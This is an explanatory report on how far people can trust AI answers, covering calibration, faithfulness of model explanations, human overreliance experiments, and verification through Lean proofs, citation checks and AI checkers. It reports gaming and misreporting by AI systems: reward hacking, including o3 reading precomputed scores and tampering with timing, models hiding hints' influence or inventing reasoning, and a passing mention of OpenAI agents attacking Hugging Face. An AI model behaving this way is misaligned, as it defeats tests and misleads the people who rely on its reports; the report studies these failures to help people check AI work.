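Other researchers have changed how models are trained. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer and rewarded them for both accuracy and a good Brier score. This improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a similar reward for models that answer from retrieved documents. That reward lowered calibration error on all three question sets tested.

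A model rewarded only for calibration could answer wrongly on purpose, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions that prevent this. One reward that works gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. If a model has a probability q of being right and states it honestly, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q², so it always gains by being right more often.

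A developer can also train a separate program to decide which of a model's answers to show, without changing the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared such a selector with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. On one set of trivia questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Training the model itself to abstain brought no consistent gain.

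On a second set of questions, however, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers. Moon had the same problem with a filter he adjusted on one set of questions and used on another. A developer's figures for such a filter may therefore not hold for the questions customers ask.

### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is and get a reply such as "90%". Someone with access to the model's internal figures can also calculate the probability it gave to the words of its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two measures are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated by one and badly by the other. Companies often withhold the probabilities, so most users have only the confidence the model states.

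Neither figure directly measures the chance that an answer is true. A model may give the word "Paris" a lower probability because it could also have written "the city of Paris", which is equally right. Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

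*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their word probabilities on identical answers, across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.43 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for word probabilities. But the word probabilities depended heavily on the text that came before the answer when the researchers measured them. They averaged 15% after only the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This change alone reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations.

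The prompt also affected how well the word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 70% of the time. It had the higher word probability 57% of the time with the bare question and 76% with the original prompt. A claim that one method beats the other therefore means little without details of how they were measured.

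How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports results for seven models on a multiple-choice knowledge test. In African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for word probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal. An average gap of 56 points makes stated confidence almost useless as a probability. Someone who had learned from English conversations how far to believe a model's "90%" could be badly misled after switching to one of these languages.

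### Explanations as evidence

Users can also ask a model for its reasons, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what led to the answer. A persuasive explanation may be unfaithful, just as a person may give a respectable reason for a choice they made for other reasons.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint's influence 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged this influence better than its size did.

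A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

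The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a model's silence about a hint suggests that the hint had no influence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed an answer, and the model never admits to an influence that was not there. If the explanation does not mention the hint, the reader should lower that chance to about 38% for Seed-1.6-Flash and about 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An admission from either model would raise the chance to 100%, so admissions are much stronger evidence than silence.

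Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of such research, recounts how Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model had made up plausible reasoning for an answer it had been given, with no sign of this in the text.

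The review also discusses evidence that written reasoning influences the answer more when a problem takes more computation and when the model was trained specifically to reason. So the working shown for a long calculation is probably a better record of how the model reached its answer than the reasons it gives for a quick judgement, such as which of two job applicants is stronger. An unfaithful explanation can still contain a sound argument, and a reader who can check each step of a proof does not need to know how the model found it.

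## How people rely on AI answers

An AI answer can help or harm a user only if the user accepts it. Researchers have therefore run many experiments in which people receive AI advice, some of it wrong, and decide whether to take it. People usually accept some of the wrong advice and reject some of the right advice. Most attempts to correct this change how much advice people take more than how well they tell good advice from bad.

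### The four outcomes

AI advice can be right or wrong, and a user can accept or reject it. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each get AI advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 75 of them, and each user accepts its advice 70 times.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 53 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 7 | 22 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 2 | 17 |
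| Wrong advice rejected | 23 | 8 |
| Questions the user gets right | 91 | 61 |

Ana and Ben trust the AI equally on average, but Ana gets 30 more questions right because she can usually tell when it is wrong. Ben accepts right and wrong advice at almost the same rate. He would do better if he accepted all of it, getting 75 questions right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses the term *appropriate reliance* for telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

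Real people can be much more like Ben than like Ana. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. In every 100 decisions, participants accepted right advice about 54 times and wrong advice 15 times, and rejected right advice 21 times and wrong advice 10 times. They made about 64 correct decisions, 11 fewer than if they had accepted all the advice. Rejecting the advice introduced an error about twice as often as it fixed one.

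People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments that found this result on average.

### Why trust ratings do not measure reliance

Many researchers have simply asked people how much they trust a system. Ana and Ben might give the same rating, so the question would miss what matters most about them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. An office worker who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its summary to save time.

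People may not distinguish between the questions that researchers ask about trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The three ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 with one another, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough either, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore have people answer first, then show them the advice and see whether they switch. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

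weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees the AI's estimate of 600 and settles on 550, the weight they gave the advice is 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

These methods suit a single piece of advice with a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that chatbots often produce long, partly correct texts over many turns of conversation. A user may accept the facts in an answer but reject its conclusion, or adopt its framing of a question without noticing. The experiments below therefore cover only a small part of how people use chatbots.

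### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers knew about both errors long before chatbots. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system, which can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it even when they should use it.

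Later experiments suggest that the same person can defer too much or too little, depending on the situation and on what the AI displays.

People can defer strongly to a chatbot when they choose to consult it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tend to have a tempting wrong answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in the first experiment opened the optional chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. People answered correctly about 46% of the time without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

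Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and found it more often in people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability. Deferring was not necessarily a bad policy, because the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. On these figures, it would help overall if it were right more than about 38% of the time. The follow rates cover only people who chose to ask for help. The car buyers, who saw advice whether they wanted it or not, rejected 28% of the right advice.

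### Confidence that helps and confidence that misleads

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) produced both errors in the same 184 people by changing how confident the AI appeared. Participants tried each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that suggested the right answer to 10 of the puzzles.

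On eight puzzles the confidence label fitted the advice, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

The misleading labels made people both too trusting and too suspicious. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for participants who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice, comparing those who ended up wrong with those who stayed right. The index was 0.14 when the label fitted and 0.46 when it misled. A similar index for participants who started wrong and failed to take right advice rose much more, from 0.54 to 6.29. An AI that expressed too little confidence in good advice therefore caused a great deal of underreliance.

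The fitting labels were more informative than a real system's are likely to be, since "high" always meant the advice was right and "low" always meant it was wrong. Over the whole session, though, the high and low labels were right eight times and wrong seven times, hardly better than chance, and people still heeded them. The size of the effect is uncertain because each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

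Most chatbots don't display a confidence label, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people could do this. Participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see.

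For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities favored the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the models' explanations did not convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

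In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and began them with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants were less confident in answers with more doubtful wording. Longer explanations also made them more confident, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then used these responses to simulate an assistant that sounded unsure only when its internal probability was low. People's estimates matched the model's accuracy better and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer without help, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the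 model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Telling people about a system's limits

A developer can also warn users before they start. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 British adults, who each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Every assessment included scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the prediction's reliability, along with a picture showing which areas had influenced the prediction.

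Participants first read one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, another showed confident predictions by the AI, a third showed unconfident ones, and a fourth showed one of each. The fifth also explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. The researchers then compared participants' ratings with how well the AI had performed.

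Disclosing this weakness had small and inconsistent effects on the ratings of individual predictions. It had no reliable effect on a longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as their general willingness to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

The ratings did not become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 cases either. Participants never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they could not see when the AI had been wrong. They also made no medical decisions, so a disclosure might affect what people do even if it barely changes their ratings. Still, a developer that publishes a system's limits cannot assume that users will adjust their trust correctly.

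### Misjudging the benefit

People also decide whether to use AI for a job at all, often based on their own impression of how much it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested such impressions with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

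| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| What programmers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What the researchers measured | 19% more |

The programmers' impressions were still wrong by about 40 percentage points after they had finished the work, even though they had recorded their working times themselves. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in working time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

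The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though the margins of error for both groups included zero.

The true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR therefore regards the results as very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Programmers may therefore have some sense of where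 AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

People now report much larger benefits. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI encourages people to do quick tasks that matter less. AI has improved enough since early 2025 that large gains are plausible, but the survey cannot confirm them. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

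METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have estimated more accurately because they knew about the earlier trial, but METR acknowledges that they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work.

### Which remedies work

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

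One group saw the ordinary advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with highlights on the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. A fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer. The table below shows the results for the logic questions and for the car-price experiment, in which some participants saw explanations and some saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.

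| Remedy | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify (logic) | Fell | Rose |
| Highlighting improbable words (logic) | Fell | Fell, possibly by chance |
| Reasoning without the answer (logic) | Fell | Fell, possibly by chance |
| Explanations (cars) | 60% to 62%, possibly by chance | 70% to 75% |
| Separate verdicts (cars) | 58% to 64% | 70% to 75% |

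**Warnings.** Of the three remedies Bo and colleagues tested, only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to accept good advice and reject bad, and it did so only on the logic questions, not on the jars. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. Even with help, participants got 46% of the logic questions right, when they could have got 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

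Highlighting improbable words and withholding the answer reduced overreliance mostly by making people rely less on the AI overall. On the jar task, highlighting made people less willing to fully adopt good advice. Withholding the answer led more people to ignore good advice and made the task take significantly longer. Showing a second opinion can have the same drawback. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI reduced reliance whether or not the AI was right. These methods don't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they may suit a task where a wrong answer is dangerous and rejecting a right one does little harm.

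**Explanations.** In the car experiment, explanations and separate verdicts had the opposite effect, making people accept more advice. This improved their decisions because the AI was right 75% of the time. With both features, people accepted 77% of right advice instead of 68%, but rejected only 35% of wrong advice instead of 44%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the two features together would reduce their accuracy.

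Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the photograph and technical verdicts agreed or not. Participants still treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no detectable difference to participants' decisions.

Other research on explanations is mixed. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations alone failed to reduce overreliance or even increased it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile. A legal chatbot that links to the exact clause it relies on lets the user check its answer, while three fluent paragraphs about the clause may only sound convincing. In one experiment that Mishra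 and colleagues cite, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers, probably because readers could spot the inconsistencies.

**Forced second looks.** Designers can require people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, or to stop and examine its work. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that answering first reduces overreliance and can improve joint performance, though it takes more effort. But it is far from a complete solution. Everyone in the experiments with logic puzzles, law-school questions and jars answered first, and many still followed bad advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways to make people examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. It found few statistically significant differences in overreliance and none in underreliance, whether the methods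 were compared with each other or with no second look.

**Feedback on errors.** People can't learn when an AI is wrong if nobody tells them, as in the skin-lesion experiment. In Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, repeated feedback helped people who had been too trusting when information was withheld. But algorithm aversion is a response to seeing errors, so feedback could also make people reject good advice. The value of feedback probably depends on how much detail it gives. Someone who learns only that a chatbot got 5 of 20 answers wrong knows roughly how often to accept its advice, but not when. If they also learn that all five errors involved dates, they can check the dates and accept more of the rest.

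## Checking an answer instead of trusting it

People are bad at judging whether an AI answer is right just by reading it, but they can often check it in other ways. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and a programmer can run a program. These checks take time or money, though, and some catch far more errors than others.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

cost of the check < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss if the error goes uncaught

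Suppose a chatbot drafts the payment terms for a contract, with a 5% chance of a mistake. An accountant would catch 80% of mistakes, and an uncaught one would cost the business $1,000. The accountant's check is worth 0.05 × 0.80 × $1,000, or $40, so the business should pay an accountant who charges $30 but not one who charges $60. If an uncaught mistake would cost $100,000, even a $3,000 review would make sense.

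This rule leaves out false alarms. If the accountant also rejects 10% of correct drafts, and each unnecessary rewrite costs $100, false alarms cost an average of 0.95 × 0.10 × $100, or $9.50, per draft, which reduces the value of the check to $30.50.

When every available check costs too much, using the draft unchecked makes sense only if it saves the business more than $50, the average loss from an unchecked draft.

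The chance of error is often the hardest number to estimate. Someone who gives a chatbot the same kind of task every day can check a sample of its answers thoroughly and count the mistakes. But even if all 50 answers in a sample are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

### An answer that anyone can test

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. One example concerns ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages. The US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2000 with a set of recommended mathematical curves. Each curve depends on a number called a seed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to give itself a secret way to break the system.

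Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds, in which an NSA employee made them from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story. In under 30 minutes, the model worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

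Anyone can check this answer without trusting Claude or Anthropic. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) described writing his own program to test the answer, for which he had offered a reward three years earlier. If the program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and reads its output 20 bytes at a time, the 1,842nd block is the seed of the curve P-256. A 20-byte block has about 10^48 possible values. Even a search through every second of 1997 and 1998, checking several thousand blocks for each, would cover fewer than 10^12 of them, so a match by luck is practically impossible.

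Despite the match, the procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. The conclusion about security also takes a further argument. If the NSA had been free to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion (2^30) options, whereas the most worrying attack cryptographers had described relied on about 2^70. Anyone with some programming skill can confirm where the seeds came from, but many of them would need an expert to tell them whether the argument about security holds.

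### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematical proofs can take years to check by hand. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that mathematicians can avoid relying on expert readers by breaking a proof into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. A computer had checked Helfgott's result this way by November 2026.

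Lean is the most popular tool among mathematicians for checking proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody needs to read every line to know that the theorem follows.

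People do have to read the theorem, because the kernel can't tell whether the code means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives two lines of code that look like this theorem. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded version is false.

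That mistake would soon be noticed, since no proof of the false version could pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally added the condition that a is less than zero. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

The effort needed to rule out such mistakes varies widely. One of OpenAI's recent results is that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error. By contrast, the company Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions.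 Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were right. This makes sense because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

Readers should also find out what a proof assumes. Lean lets authors add their own assumptions or leave a marked gap, and a simple command lists any that a theorem depends on. Someone must also run the check, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it pass, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

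Finally, the kernel could have a bug that lets a false proof through. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers responded by supplying four more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) recommends running them together. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method never accepts a contradiction. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

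### The 722 manuscripts

Formal proof became a practical question for many mathematicians on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count, and Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. But the code did not always cover a paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, solves an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered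 its main theorem.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," in a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

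By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals in 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors people found within a day. The withdrawals also show that one error can invalidate several papers. A manuscript on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could undermine it.

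Readers therefore have good reason to trust the formally proved results more than the others. Some of the formal statements still needed a human reader in November, but Xena had no reason to expect any of them to fail. Dismissing all 722 papers because of three withdrawals would mean rejecting a lot of correct mathematics.

Human mathematicians make mistakes too. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Formal checking used to be impractical for most papers, and early attempts to automate it went badly. Meta's formal versions of 26 textbooks, announced in May 2026, turned out to be full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. By November, Anthropic could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, down from 11 days in September. Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a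 subscription to a leading AI model can follow. As checking gets easier, even papers that are probably right become worth checking under the rule.

### A check of minutes that lawyers skipped

A citation is much easier to check than a theorem. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions didn't exist. Instead, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

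The case was widely reported, but other lawyers kept making the same mistake. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, and it had passed 500 cases by November 2025. It can't show how often AI citations are false, because it leaves out lawyers who checked their citations and false ones that nobody noticed.

This was a poor decision under the checking rule. If only 1% of citations were invented, a search caught nearly all of them, and the only loss was a $5,000 fine, checking each citation would be worth about $50. A search costs a small fraction of that, and the real losses also include damage to the client's case and the lawyer's reputation.

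Lawyers may skip the check because a citation with a case name, court and date looks as if somebody has already checked it. When the decisions don't exist, the opposing side spends hours searching for them and the court has to sort out the confusion, so a lawyer who counts only their own losses will check less than they should.

A chatbot can also cite a real decision for something the court never held, and a lawyer has to read the decision to catch that. This takes longer than checking that the case exists, so it makes sense to start with the decisions the argument most depends on.

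### Passing the test without doing the task

Programmers check code mostly by testing it on inputs with known answers. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that identifies leap years, and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes all three tests but gets 2100 wrong. This is an ordinary mistake, and a better choice of tests would catch it.

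If the model can see the tests, it can write a program that contains only the three expected answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because training rewards models for passing tests and some learn to pass them without doing the work. In June 2025 METR described how OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a faster program, wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the timing. The attack on Hugging Face also began with OpenAI agents that had a coding test to solve.

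Reward hacking makes checks less likely to catch errors. A set of tests might catch 80% of a careless programmer's mistakes but far fewer of the mistakes made by a model that has learned to pass tests. A developer who measured the tests on human mistakes would overestimate how well they catch the model's.

One way to check a model's work is to keep some tests out of its reach. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Public tests measured the agents' progress, so they could have found methods that improved little except the scores. The researchers therefore tried the best methods on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held up. The agents'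 best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

### Work that has no cheap check

Chen and colleagues could check the agents' work because tests for deception and flattery already existed. Much other work has no such test. If a model recommends one research project over another, checking that recommendation could require doing both projects, and people might still disagree about which was more useful.

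In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models make this kind of choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal.

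They estimated that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would agree on 46 on average, give or take about five. The model may therefore have had some ability to pick the better proposal, but the evidence is thin.

The test also measures only agreement with experienced researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

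The agents that Chen and colleagues tested beat experienced researchers, but the agents had test scores to guide them. A developer can't assume a model that does well at such work will also judge proposals well.

A judge that does no better than chance is useless, because it rejects half of the good proposals along with half of the bad ones. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated research is most dangerous on tasks like these, because people with flawed judgement may let a model's errors pass. People can still check the parts of a proposal that have definite answers, such as whether the cited results exist and whether the experiment has already been done. These checks make the proposal more reliable, but they do not show that it is a good idea.

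### When one AI checks another

AI systems now produce more than people can read, so developers and users increasingly use one model to check another's output. This can work well if the checker catches many errors and rejects few correct answers. Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first misses.

Take the earlier draft, with its 5% chance of a mistake and a loss of $1,000. A first AI checker that catches 80% of mistakes reduces the chance of an uncaught one to 1%. Suppose a second checker also catches 80% when used alone. Its value depends on how far the two share their blind spots:

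| What the second checker does with mistakes the first missed | Chance of an uncaught mistake | Value of the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of them | 0.2% | $8 |
| Never catches half of them, and catches 80% of the rest | 0.6% | $4 |
| Misses all of them | 1% | $0 |

In the last case, a second approval adds nothing, but a user who assumed the checkers were independent would think the draft five times safer than it was. Models can share blind spots because they learned from much of the same text or because one developer trained both. The overlap is greatest when a model checks its own answer, as the lawyer who questioned ChatGPT about its own citation found out. Asking a model the same question twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, also misses any mistake it makes both times.

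Models from different companies sometimes disagree more than researchers expect. For *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three AI judges read small models' answers and labelled whether each one flagged a risk. The researchers predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77%. At least one of the two was wrong on each of the other 23%. People can use these disagreements to choose which answers to examine themselves. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both judges can be wrong in the same way.

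Lean's developers show how to make two checkers fail differently. The method used by the kernel con-leche has been proven correct, so any remaining bug is most likely in the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, a programming language that uses separate software for that step, and proved that the translation follows the same method. De Moura points out that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. AI did much of the work on both kernels, but users can rely on the machine-checked proofs instead of the AI.

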